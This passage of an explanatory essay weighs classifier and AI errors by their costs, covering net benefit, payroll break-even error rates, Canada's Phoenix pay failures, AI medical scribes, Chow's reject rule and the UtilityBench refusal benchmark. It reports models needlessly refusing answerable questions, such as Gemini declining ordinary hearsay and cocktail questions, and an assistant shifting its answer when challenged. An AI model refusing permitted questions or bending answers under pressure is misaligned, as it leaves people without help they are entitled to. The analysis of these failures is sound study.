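The last factor converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to an exchange rate. If a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, the threshold is 10%, and missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating nobody.

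In their hypothetical study, 10% of men have a dangerous cancer, and a test detects 40% of these cancers while wrongly flagging 10% of the other men. The test is 85% accurate, whereas never doing a biopsy would be 90% accurate. But at a threshold of 10%, the test's net benefit is 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies, while doing a biopsy on everyone or on nobody has a net benefit of zero. The test has a higher net benefit than either policy at any threshold between about 7% and 31%.

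The three measures put the fraud detectors in the same order:

| | Expected cost per payment | Weighted accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | $0.595 | 96.0% | 0.0188 |
| Flagging everything | $4.90 | 67.1% | 0.0102 |
| Detector B | $9.505 | 36.2% | 0.0010 |
| Detector C | $10.00 | 32.9% | 0 |

Expected cost, weighted accuracy and net benefit always agree in this way if they use the same decisions, cases and cost ratio, because each is a rescaled version of the total cost. Expected cost requires a team to know both costs in the same unit, but it gives an amount the team can compare with the price of the component. Weighted accuracy requires only the ratio of the costs. Net benefit requires the threshold, which is equivalent to the ratio but may be easier to ask about. A doctor who can't put a price on a missed cancer may still know how many biopsies are too many to find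 one cancer.

### Where the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement is about scale. Ferrer prefers normalised expected cost to net benefit because a value of 1 always marks the point where a system becomes useless. The best possible net benefit equals the base rate, so a score of 0.0188 looks tiny but is close to the maximum when the base rate is 0.02. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that decision scientists see this dependence on the base rate as an advantage, because a model can do more good where a disease is common.

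A more important difference is how the evaluator chooses the threshold. With net benefit, the evaluator calculates it from the costs of errors. In van Calster and colleagues' account of expected cost, the evaluator looks for the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data. The two thresholds are the same if the model is calibrated, but models often aren't.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The usual threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, so a missed malignancy counts as much as nine unnecessary operations. At this threshold, ADNEX missed 20 malignant tumours and flagged 164 benign ones. If an unnecessary operation has a cost of 1, the expected cost was 0.38 per woman. A threshold of 6% gave the lowest expected cost, 0.35.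 The difference is probably due to miscalibration. There were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted, so an estimate of 6% often meant a considerably higher risk.

A hospital that uses ADNEX with its unadjusted 10% threshold will incur the higher cost, so that figure is more realistic. The lower figure shows what the hospital could gain by adjusting the threshold, though it is slightly optimistic because it comes from the same data. Ferrer's own definition avoids this problem by scoring the decisions the system actually made.

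Accuracy is misleading for this model. When van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its estimates became more realistic and it caught more of the malignant tumours at the 10% threshold, but it also flagged more benign tumours, so its accuracy fell. They call a measure "improper" if a model with wrong probabilities can be expected to score better than one with the right probabilities, and show that accuracy is improper at any threshold other than 50%.

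### When the base rate changes

Costs determine the threshold, but the total cost also depends on the base rate. If fraud falls to 20 payments in 10,000, detector A misses one fraud and raises about 193 false alarms, for a total cost of about $1,465. Flagging nothing would cost $10,000, so the detector is still worth using despite its low precision. Flagging everything would cost $49,900, making it the worst option, although it was better than flagging nothing at the old base rate.

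The estimated probabilities need to change too. Elkan's formula for adjusting them assumes that frauds and genuine payments each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. If the detector gave a payment a 5% chance of fraud when the base rate was 2%, the correct figure at a base rate of 0.2% is about 0.5%. With the threshold still at 1%, the payment is no longer worth flagging.

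The future base rate is often uncertain, for instance when several hospitals with different patients will use the same model. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, ask the evaluator for the lowest and highest plausible base rates, keep the cost ratio fixed, and average the net benefit over the range. The average gives equal weight to equal changes in the log odds, so for a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half the weight is on rates below one in 1,000. The model needs to be calibrated only for probabilities that could affect a decision somewhere in the range.

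This kind of analysis was applied to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model's accuracy differed between Black and white patients, but entirely because the two groups had different death rates. At equal base rates, the model did consistently worse for Black patients. The public dataset was too small for firm conclusions about the model, but the example shows how a difference in base rates can hide a difference in quality. When the costs are also uncertain, the method's formulas become opaque and slow to compute.

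### When nobody knows the exact costs

Lombardo and colleagues accept that the costs of errors are hard to estimate and often vary between cases. But the decision still depends on those costs, even if nobody estimates them. As Vickers and colleagues point out, a model that estimates a 40% risk of cancer is of no use to a doctor who can't say whether 40% is high. Any threshold implies a ratio between the costs of false positives and false negatives, and a team that picks the most accurate model has chosen a ratio of one to one.

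Many researchers make that choice by default. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the general machine learning conference and the fairness conference, over half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy. At the health conference, a measure based on the ROC curve was more common.

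A rough range of costs is often enough to choose between options. Detector A is cheaper than B and C whenever a missed fraud costs more than one false alarm, and cheaper than flagging everything as long as a missed fraud costs less than 961 false alarms. The bank doesn't need to know whether a missed fraud costs 20, 100 or 500 times as much as a false alarm, because A is the cheapest of the four options in every case.

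The same reasoning worked for ADNEX, where clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. These thresholds imply that they judged a missed malignancy to be between 1.5 and 19 times as bad as an unnecessary operation. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on nobody across the whole range. The clinicians could therefore agree to use it without agreeing on how bad each error was, although they would still need to choose a threshold for each patient. Zellinger and Thomson also found that the best language model often stayed the same over a wide range of prices.

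A range for the cost ratio isn't enough to choose a detector if the best one changes within that range. Suppose the bank is also considering detector D, which catches 198 of the 200 frauds but raises 1,500 false alarms. Compared with A, it prevents eight more frauds but raises 1,310 more false alarms, so it is cheaper only if a missed fraud costs more than about 164 false alarms. If the bank thinks the ratio is between 50 and 300, either detector could be the right one. But the bank now only needs to find out whether the ratio is above or below about 164, which is a much easier question.

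An evaluator who can't find out the exact ratio of error costs can average over a range of ratios. Lombardo and colleagues do this for weighted accuracy, using the probabilities the evaluator assigns to different values of the weight w. They show that if the range is narrow, its midpoint gives nearly the same result. In *A Consequentialist Critique*, Flores and colleagues propose a similar average based on the Brier score, the mean squared difference between estimated probabilities and outcomes. The ordinary Brier score in effect averages over every possible cost ratio, including ones no doctor would accept, so they restrict it to a plausible range.

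Scoring models only over the relevant decision thresholds can change which one ranks best. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is above a threshold, which sources put at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of which they had tuned for decisions near 2%. Over all possible thresholds, the tuned model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662, and moderate changes to those limits didn't affect the result.

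Averages are less reliable when the options are close, because the result depends on how likely the evaluator assumes each possible cost to be. Suppose that a false alarm costs $5 and a missed fraud costs between $250 and $1,500. If every dollar amount in that range is equally likely, detector D is cheaper on average, at $9,250 compared with $9,700 for A. If every doubling is equally likely, so that a cost between $250 and $500 is as likely as one between $500 and $1,000, A is cheaper, at about $7,900 compared with $8,900. Both assumptions are reasonable when the cost is unknown, so the comparison of averages here mostly reflects an arbitrary choice between them.

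The bank may not have to choose a single detector. Provost and Fawcett proved that a team can discard any classifier that is never the cheapest under any combination of costs and base rates. Switching between the remaining classifiers, or mixing them, still gives the lowest expected cost available under every combination. The bank could drop B, which is never cheaper than both A and C, and keep A and D. It could then use D for payments above about $820, where a missed fraud costs more than 164 false alarms, and A for smaller ones, provided that the two detectors' error rates don't depend on payment size.

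## Why can fuzzy search be wrong often and payroll almost never?

A shop's search box can be worth having even if its first result is usually wrong, but a payroll component that gets one payslip in 50 wrong probably loses its owner money. The break-even formula, V ÷ (V + L), shows how far apart their acceptable error rates are.

Suppose a good first result saves a customer 20 seconds of browsing and a bad one wastes 5 seconds. With these invented timings, the break-even error rate is 20 ÷ 25, or 80%. The search box saves customers time on average as long as more than one first result in five is good.

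The average payroll error cost companies $291 in a 2022 survey by the accountancy firm EY, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. EY questioned 508 people, mostly HR professionals, at US companies with 250 to 10,000 employees. If automation saves $2 per payslip, an invented figure, the break-even error rate is 2 ÷ 293, or about 0.7%.

An employer with 5,000 staff and a 2% error rate issues 100 wrong payslips in every pay run. At $291 each, these errors cost $29,100, while the 4,900 correct payslips save $9,800, so the employer loses $19,300 per run. At an error rate of 0.5%, it would gain about $2,700 per run.

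The limit also depends on the type of error. Sick time that nobody entered was the most expensive type in the survey, at $705. Mistakes in timekeeping and expenses were much more common and cost less. Paycom, a payroll software company, reports that EY found 1,139 such errors a year per 1,000 employees, costing about $250,000, or $219 each.

| Use | Gain from a right output | Loss from a wrong output | Break-even error rate |
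|---|---|---|---|
| Search, customer skips the bad result | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 80% |
| Search, bad result wastes a minute | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 25% |
| Payroll, timekeeping or expense error | $2 | $219 | 0.9% |
| Payroll, average error | $2 | $291 | 0.7% |
| Payroll, sick time not entered | $2 | $705 | 0.3% |

The comparison would hold even if the invented figures were far off. For the two error limits to match, a bad search result would have to waste about 48 minutes, or automation would have to save more than $1,100 per payslip.

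The $291 figure probably understates the total harm, because it covers only the employer's costs. HR Dive also describes a poll in which Americans who had experienced a payroll error in 2022 often reported skipping utility bills, overdrawing their accounts or missing a rent or mortgage payment.

EY's survey also gives an average payroll accuracy of 80%, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the average of 15 corrections the same companies made per pay period. If a fifth of payslips were wrong, 15 corrections would cover the errors in only 75 payslips, and even the smallest companies in the survey had 250 employees. Either most errors went uncorrected or the 80% isn't a share of payslips. A component with a 2% error rate would look ten times better than existing payroll if compared with the 80% figure, but an employer needs to measure its own error rate to know whether the component is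 an improvement.

### Why a bad search result costs so little

A bad search result wastes only 5 seconds because the customer can recognize it and skip it. Someone who types "blutooth hedphones" knows what headphones look like, so they notice at once if a result is a phone charger. Even if the first result is right only 60% of the time, most customers will find the right headphones if they appear in the first ten results 98% of the time, and nothing irreversible happens until they pay. A programmer who can test repeated attempts also needs only one good one.

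Now suppose the shop replaces the results page with an assistant that orders the top result automatically. The search engine makes the same mistakes as before, but the customer discovers them when the parcel arrives. If returning the wrong item takes 20 minutes, the break-even error rate falls from 80% to 1.6%.

Payroll is more like the assistant than the results page. It produces one amount per employee, with no alternatives to choose from, and the bank pays that amount. In *Payroll pulse*, an article for payroll professionals, Wood puts the point of no return at the moment the employer releases the payment file to the bank. Until then, someone can easily fix a mistake by correcting a number on a screen, but afterwards the employer has to recover money from an employee or make an extra payment to one.

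Many employees can't easily tell from their payslips whether they were paid the right amount, because they would need to know their hours, pay rates, deductions and tax. Someone who is overpaid has less reason to ask. One mistake can also cause many wrong payments. If a clerk enters the wrong hourly rate, every payslip that uses it is wrong until someone notices.

Employers also have a legal duty to pay the right amount on time, whereas a shop has no duty to show its customers a particular search result. An employer therefore can't treat the break-even rate as permission to underpay 0.7% of its staff, even if doing so would save money overall. In EY's survey, one company in six had faced litigation over payroll errors, and these companies reported 32 complaints on average.

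### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's federal government introduced a new pay system, Phoenix, in 2016 as part of a wider payroll reform that also centralised much of the work. It expected the reform to save about $70 million a year. The reform eliminated about 1,200 pay advisor positions and created 460 at a central office.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) reports that about 30% of sampled employees had an error in their pay in April 2016, and 51% had one a year later. Over the financial year, 62% received the wrong pay at least once. By June 2017, departments estimated that the government owed $228 million to 51,000 underpaid employees, while 59,000 overpaid employees owed it $295 million. That is roughly $4,500 per underpaid employee and $5,000 per overpaid employee.

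Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem and about another year to understand it better. It wasn't tracking pay errors, and told the auditors that it couldn't be expected to measure the causes because they were too varied. The government's terms of employment require most pay changes to take effect within about 30 days, but employees waited more than three months on average.

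Phoenix was conventional software, so none of this involved AI. To apply more than 80,000 pay rules, the department had added over 200 custom programs to a commercial product. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* blames the department's management of the project. Executives launched Phoenix without full testing, without some critical functions and without an adequate contingency plan. They had also cancelled a pilot that would have assessed whether it was ready.

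The Canadian radio station CKOM reports that the government has spent at least $3.5 billion on Phoenix since 2017. That equals 50 years of the expected savings, though some of the money presumably paid for ordinary operation. A preliminary estimate in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) puts the cost of a replacement called Dayforce at more than $4.2 billion.

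Payroll errors are reversible in principle, but overpayments have also been hard to recover. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Commentary on the 2024–2025 Financial Audits* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the central pay office was still trying to collect more than $472 million. Almost half of this debt was over five years old, and the government had set an allowance of $164 million, about a third of the total, for money it might never get back.

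### Is Phoenix now 98% accurate?

The official figures for Phoenix are now much better. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Canada’s Ongoing Efforts to Improve HR and Pay* (2025) gives an average payroll accuracy of 98.1% for 2024, and the department's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) gives 98.4% for 2025. The government makes about 12.3 million payments a year, so an error rate of 1.9% would mean about 234,000 wrong payments.

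The auditor's figure for a similar period is much higher. In its sample, 29% of employees had an error in their basic pay, or in their extra pay for temporarily doing a more senior job, during the 2024–25 financial year. The two figures may be compatible, because the auditor's counts people and the earlier one counts payments. If each of the year's 26 payments had an independent 1.9% chance of error, about 39% of employees would have at least one wrong payment. The share would be lower if the same people were paid wrongly several times in a row, as tends to happen when an error persists until someone fixes it. At the end of the year, 21% of the sampled employees were still waiting for a correction.

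An accuracy rate also depends on what counts as accurate. For a similar indicator, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Percentage of pay transactions processed that are accurate and on time* defines accuracy as correct calculation from gross to net pay. By that definition, a payslip that Phoenix calculates correctly from the wrong hours is accurate. The 98.4% may use a broader definition, since the department attributes most of the remaining errors to HR staff who enter information late or incorrectly.

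The auditor's sample suggests the same cause. About two thirds of the employees with errors had them because of data entry mistakes and about a third because of delays. Phoenix's calculations did not cause the errors, so an employer that tested only the calculations would have found almost nothing wrong.

Reading forms and entering data is the part of payroll that a language model is most likely to take over. The Canadian government has already started automating this work. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) describes an assistant called AIVA, meant to automate simple new cases so staff can concentrate on complex ones.

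### Tasks that are only right or wrong

Some people say a model shouldn't do payroll at all, because payroll has exact answers and a model's output is only probably right. The technology analyst Benedict Evans made the best-known version of this argument in his January 2025 essay *Are better models better?* For some tasks, such as generating pictures, a better model gives better results. For others, such as drafting an email, the user can easily see and fix mistakes. But many dull, time-consuming tasks have answers that are either "right or not right", and Evans concluded that he couldn't use a language model for these if he would have to repeat the work to check it.

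Evans tested this by asking ChatGPT how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, gave a wrong number. It was still wrong after Evans pointed it to the census, uploaded the document and explained where to look. Evans was most bothered that he couldn't have spotted the mistakes without finding the number himself. A model that was right more often wouldn't have solved this, because he still wouldn't have known which answers to trust.

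The break-even formula counts checking as a running cost. When checking an answer takes as long as finding it, the cost equals the gain and the limit on the error rate falls to zero, so the model isn't worth using however rarely it is wrong. It can become worth using if it makes checking faster, for example by giving the exact page and row of the table, or if it becomes accurate enough that the user doesn't need to check every answer.

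Evans mentioned the second possibility himself, suggesting that models might eventually be right 99.99% of the time. That would pass the break-even test for payroll, because one error in 10,000, at $291 each, costs about 3 cents per payslip, compared with a saving of $2. So I think the cost of an undetected error and the cost of checking matter more than whether a task has an exact answer. Whether a search finds the right headphones is also a yes-or-no question, but nobody needs it to be right 99.99% of the time.

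GPT-4o's failure on one census table is weak evidence about what current models can do, because models have since improved a great deal on both factual questions and long tasks. Evans wrote in *AI Eats the World* (November 2025) that nobody knows how much better language models could get. For less demanding tasks, models may already be well past the threshold. Raffel suggests in *When will language models be good enough?* that smaller models which anyone can download may already be adequate for some uses.

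The difficulty of checking answers has changed less. In Oumi's more recent test of AI Overviews, more than half of the correct ones weren't fully supported by their cited sources, so a reader couldn't have confirmed every claim by following the links. A lower error rate makes it reasonable to skip checking more often, but it doesn't make the remaining errors easier to find.

### Giving the calculation to ordinary code

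Payroll teams can use a model for only part of the work. In a common design, the model interprets a request and ordinary, tested code does the calculation.

Suppose a manager writes, "Ana did six hours of overtime on Saturday." The model turns this into a record with an employee number, a date, a number of hours and a type of pay. The code checks that the employee exists and that the date falls in the current pay period. It then multiplies 6 hours by Ana's rate of $30 and by 1.5 for overtime, which gives $270. The same record always produces the same amount, so a programmer can test the code on thousands of cases with known answers.

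This design removes the model's arithmetic errors but not its reading errors. If the model records eight hours instead of six, the code will pay Ana $360, and both checks will pass. Still, comparing four fields with the manager's message is much easier than working out where a wrong total came from. Removing arithmetic errors may not be enough, since Phoenix's calculations didn't cause the errors in the auditor's latest sample.

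StewArt Media's *I stopped letting the AI do the payroll maths* (2026) describes a consultant's move to this design. A client's AI assistant had been working out staff hours from an appointment schedule that also included lunches, meetings, cancellations and split shifts. It mixed up employees' records, confused the length of appointments with start and finish times, and sometimes changed its answer when the client challenged it. The client's corrections in the chat didn't become permanent rules. The consultant tried a stronger model, then decided the workflow was the bigger problem.

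A fixed program now calculates the hours, one employee at a time and only for completed pay periods. The assistant can retrieve and explain the result, but it can't approve a timesheet or a payment. In one test, the accounting system had several earnings lines for each of two days. The old calculation added them up and produced a 66-hour week, while the new program gave no total until someone had classified the lines. This example comes from one small business, and the consultant was still testing the program in August 2026. But it shows that code also needs a rule for ambiguous data, because ordinary software can add up the wrong lines as easily as a model can.

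Evans reported that most companies automating office work with generative AI were putting the model inside conventional software in this way. He also described the reverse arrangement, in which the model selects which programs to run and what inputs to give them. The calculations would still be correct, but the model could run the wrong one. A model that can start pay runs could run payroll for the wrong month or run it twice, and either error would affect every employee.

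Employers can also check for errors after calculating payroll and before paying it. Wood recommends comparing the new pay run with earlier ones, investigating unusually large changes and reconciling the totals before releasing the file. HRTech Cube's *Study* reports on a survey of more than 300 senior leaders at multinationals by the software company UKG and the accountancy firm KPMG, in which 89% used automated tools to compare pay runs and 47% used AI in live payroll. Only 35% measured how often payroll was right the first time, so most would have struggled to tell whether AI had improved it.

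### One alarm, two responses

Errors are more acceptable in fuzzy search than in payroll because of how people use the two systems, not because of how searching and calculating work as techniques. The clearest experiment of this kept the classifier the same and changed only what happened after it raised an alarm.

Kay, Patel and Kientz, in *How Good is 85%?* (2015), asked people to imagine a home alarm that recognises members of the household and reacts when a stranger enters alone. One version texts the owner, and the other calls the police. The 24 respondents in this part of the study rated the alarm's accuracy in 16 scenarios, combining four levels of precision with four levels of recall. The scenarios gave counts of events instead of percentages, because people reason better about counts.

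Kay and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how much weight people gave to precision compared with recall. A weight of 0 means that people cared only about missed intruders, 1 means only about false alarms, and 0.5 means about both equally. The weight was 0.42 for the text message and 0.53 for the police. People tolerated false alarms more when a false alarm meant only an unnecessary text.

The difference looks small, but it can change which alarm is better. Kay and colleagues combined the two measures as precision^w × recall^(1 − w), where w is the weight. Imagine two alarms, each facing ten intruders:

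| | Intruders caught | False alarms | Score if it sends a text | Score if it calls the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive alarm | 10 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Cautious alarm | 5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The sensitive alarm is better for sending texts, and the cautious one is better for calling the police. But they have the same F1 score, because F1 gives precision and recall equal weight.

The evidence for the exact weights is thin. The 95% interval for the difference between the two versions ran from 0.01 to 0.22, so the difference could be almost zero. A separate group of 26 people, who rated the text-message alarm alongside two unrelated applications, gave it a weight of 0.30, which is about as far from 0.42 as 0.53 is. The alarms were also hypothetical, and in a second study, on weather forecasts, Kay and colleagues found that people were less sensitive to differences in accuracy between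 forecasts they really used than between hypothetical ones.

Even so, the general finding is plausible, and Kay and colleagues give another example. A sensor that detects which appliances are running can help a household find the ones that use the most electricity, and a few false positives will hardly affect the result. If parents use the same sensor to check how much television their child watches, a few false positives could start an argument.

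### When a fuzzy match has serious consequences

Fuzzy matching can be as risky as payroll when nobody checks the match. A clerk who searches the staff directory for "Maria Garcia" and sees five people can pick the right one. A component that uses the same matching code but automatically sends money to the closest match may pay the wrong person.

Matching names against official lists is a more serious example. The credit bureau TransUnion compared consumers' names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It used only first and last names, so it flagged many people who just shared a name with someone on the list. A car dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after seeing the alert on his credit report. The US Supreme Court decided his case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, in 2021.

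The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with misleading alerts in their files. TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period in question, and the Court ruled that only these people had suffered a concrete harm from the false alert. The matching failed in the same way for the other 6,332, but no business received their reports.

TransUnion could have avoided many of these errors by also comparing dates of birth. But stricter matching may miss a person who is on the list if their recorded date of birth is wrong. A bank that screens payments for sanctions may accept many false positives for this reason, provided it checks each match before refusing anyone. Election officials who look for duplicate registrations have more reason to worry about false positives. If they cancel a registration because of a wrong match, an eligible voter may find out only at the polling station,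 when it could be too late to fix.

In other searches, the more serious error is leaving out a relevant result. A lawyer who has to hand over every relevant document to the other side needs high recall, and so does a researcher collecting all the trials of a drug. A search with 80% recall misses 200 of 1,000 relevant documents. Irrelevant results take time to read, but the lawyer can see and discard them. Missing documents are much harder to notice because nothing in the list of results shows that they are missing. Someone shopping for headphones, by contrast, needs only one good result and can search again if there isn't one.

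Payroll can still use a component that is nearly always wrong. Wood suggests using AI to flag unusual payslips for staff to review before the employer pays anyone. Suppose reviewing a flag costs $3 of a clerk's time, an invented figure, and catching a real error saves the $291 from EY's survey. The tool then breaks even if one flag in 97 is right, so about 99% of its flags can be wrong. The limit for a component that sets the pay itself is 0.7%. A missed error leaves the employer no worse off than it would be without the tool, as long as staff don't relax their other checks. The calculation also assumes the clerk will still recognise the real error after dismissing 96 false alarms.

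## When should a component decline to answer?

Search and payroll need different error limits because their errors do different amounts of harm, but the harm can vary just as widely within one task. For example, an AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. It might include an irrelevant detail, such as that the patient can use a computer, or it might falsely record that the patient has diabetes. A component that estimates its chance of being right can abstain when that chance is too low, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. It should need more confidence to answer when a mistake could do more harm.

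### Grading errors by harm

Both of these mistakes happened in a trial at the University of California, Davis, which Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for omissions, hallucinations (statements the model made up), bias, and real details that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person. They rated the harm each problem could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). They gave the mistake about the computer a 1 and the mistake about diabetes a 4.

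| Problem | Notes affected | Notes with a rating of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Wrong inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| Any of these | 114 (32%) | 19 (5.3%) |

The scribe's accuracy was 68% if every problem counts as an error, or about 95% if only serious ones do. About one in six faulty notes had a serious fault. Hallucinations were less common than omissions but twice as likely to be serious, though with so few cases the difference in severity could be chance.

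The ratings are subjective, because volunteer doctors judged the notes of their own appointments and nobody else rated them. The scribe also dates from 2024, so its error rates are probably out of date.

A larger evaluation, by Asgari and colleagues, covered 12,999 sentences. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 1.47% of the sentences contained hallucinations, and 44% of those could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment. About one sentence in 155 therefore had a hallucination that serious. If errors were independent, about 12% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

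### The harm of saying too little

Errors in medical advice also vary in severity, and most of the severe ones are omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of them. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. Across 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed.

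Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that never recommends anything. It could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems.

*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models, whose omissions all did more harm on average than their statements. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for harmful statements and 1.13 for harmful omissions. One of the six models, Opus, also graded the answers, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain.

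Abstaining differs slightly from recommending nothing. If a specialist takes over the case, abstaining adds some delay and a fee, but if nobody does, the patient may go without treatment. A team needs to know which will happen before it can set a sensible threshold for declining.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for declining is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described the best policy for a pattern recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The system finds the most probable answer and gives it only if its probability is above a threshold. The threshold depends on the two costs, both measured relative to a right answer:

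decline if (chance of being wrong) × (cost of an error) > cost of declining

Suppose a component reads 10,000 invoices and is 98% accurate, so it makes 200 errors. Its calibrated confidence is 99.9% on 7,000 invoices, 99% on 1,800, 95% on 700, 80% on 300 and 60% on the last 200. A clerk reads each invoice the component declines, at a cost of $2 per invoice. For simplicity, assume the clerk never makes a mistake.

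| Minimum confidence to answer | Share answered | Errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost at $50 per error | Total cost at $500 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 | 2.0% | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | 98% | 120 | 1.2% | $6,400 | $60,400 |
| 95% | 95% | 60 | 0.6% | $4,000 | $31,000 |
| 99% | 88% | 25 | 0.3% | $3,650 | $14,900 |
| 99.9% | 70% | 7 | 0.1% | $6,350 | $9,500 |

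If an error costs $50, the component should decline when its chance of being wrong is above 4% (2 ÷ 50), which means it answers 88% of invoices. If an error costs $500, the limit is 0.4%, and it should answer only 70%. The table shows that these are the cheapest options.

A component's coverage is the share of cases it answers. Reducing coverage lowers the error rate, but each further reduction avoids fewer errors. Declining the 200 most doubtful invoices avoids 80 errors, so the clerk reads 2.5 invoices for each error avoided. Going from 88% to 70% coverage avoids only 18 more errors, and the clerk reads 100 invoices for each error avoided. That costs $200 per error, which is worthwhile if an error costs $500 but not if it costs $50.

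A vendor could truthfully advertise this component as 98% or 99.9% accurate. Buyers who see the 99.9% figure also need to ask about coverage, the share of inputs the component answers.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how often the system rejects cases at each threshold. The method works only if confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence are wrong 5% of the time. Counting the cases at each confidence level then gives the expected number of errors, even if nobody knows the right answers.

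### Adding the cost of a needless refusal

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, apply the same reasoning to language models. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one loses L, which varies with the question. Refusing a question that has an answer loses C, because the user has to get help elsewhere. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) × L on average and refusing scores −C. The model should therefore answer when:

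p ≥ (L − C) ÷ (1 + L)

This is Chow's rule again. Compared with a right answer, an error costs 1 + L and a refusal costs 1 + C.

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Confidence needed if C = 0 | If C = 2 | If C = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 97% | 91% |

When L and C are both 2, a refusal is as bad as a wrong answer, so the model may as well guess. When errors are very harmful, C matters much less.

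The formula applies only to questions that have an answer. Some questions leave out necessary information or rest on a false assumption, and refusing to answer them is right and scores 1, the same as a correct answer. If there is a 20% chance that a question is of this kind and C = 2, the confidence needed to answer rises from 70% to 76% when L is 9, and from 0% to 20% when L is 2.

### Twenty models on UtilityBench

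UtilityBench has 15,000 questions. Half have known answers and come from 17 existing tests in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should refuse.

To set the cost of a wrong answer to each question, AI judges compared four questions at a time. They picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm if an ordinary adult relied on it, and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turned these choices into a cost, L, for each question. Lei and colleagues fixed the median at 2, citing research that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The costs range from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1.

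The final score runs from 0 for the worst possible set of responses to 1 for the best. To calculate it, the benchmark ranks a model's responses by confidence, replaces them with refusals one at a time, starting with the least confident, and averages the utility over all the stages. The main comparison set C at 2 and ranked all answers above all refusals, because it didn't use stated confidence.

The 20 models scored between 0.64 and 0.82. The table shows five of them, with wrong answers and needless refusals calculated from the published rates.

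| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 91.9% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 12.6% | 26.8% | 90.4% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 22.0% | 17.1% | 88.0% | 0.76 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 82.1% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 22.4% | 2.7% | 62.4% | 0.73 |

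Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 Plus and MiMo V2.5 each answered about 61% of the answerable questions correctly. Gemini scored higher than the other two mainly because it refused more of the unanswerable questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was right much more often than any of these models but had the lowest score of the five, because it answered over a third of the questions it should have refused.

When asked which of four drugs was best for a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands, Sol chose propranolol and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused to answer. The question doesn't give a diagnosis, so the benchmark treats refusing as correct and sets the penalty for answering at 14.56. But Gemini also refused to say when evidence counts as hearsay, although that question has a standard answer. It also refused to say what kind of drink two cocktails were, although the question called them cocktails.

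### What the ranking depends on

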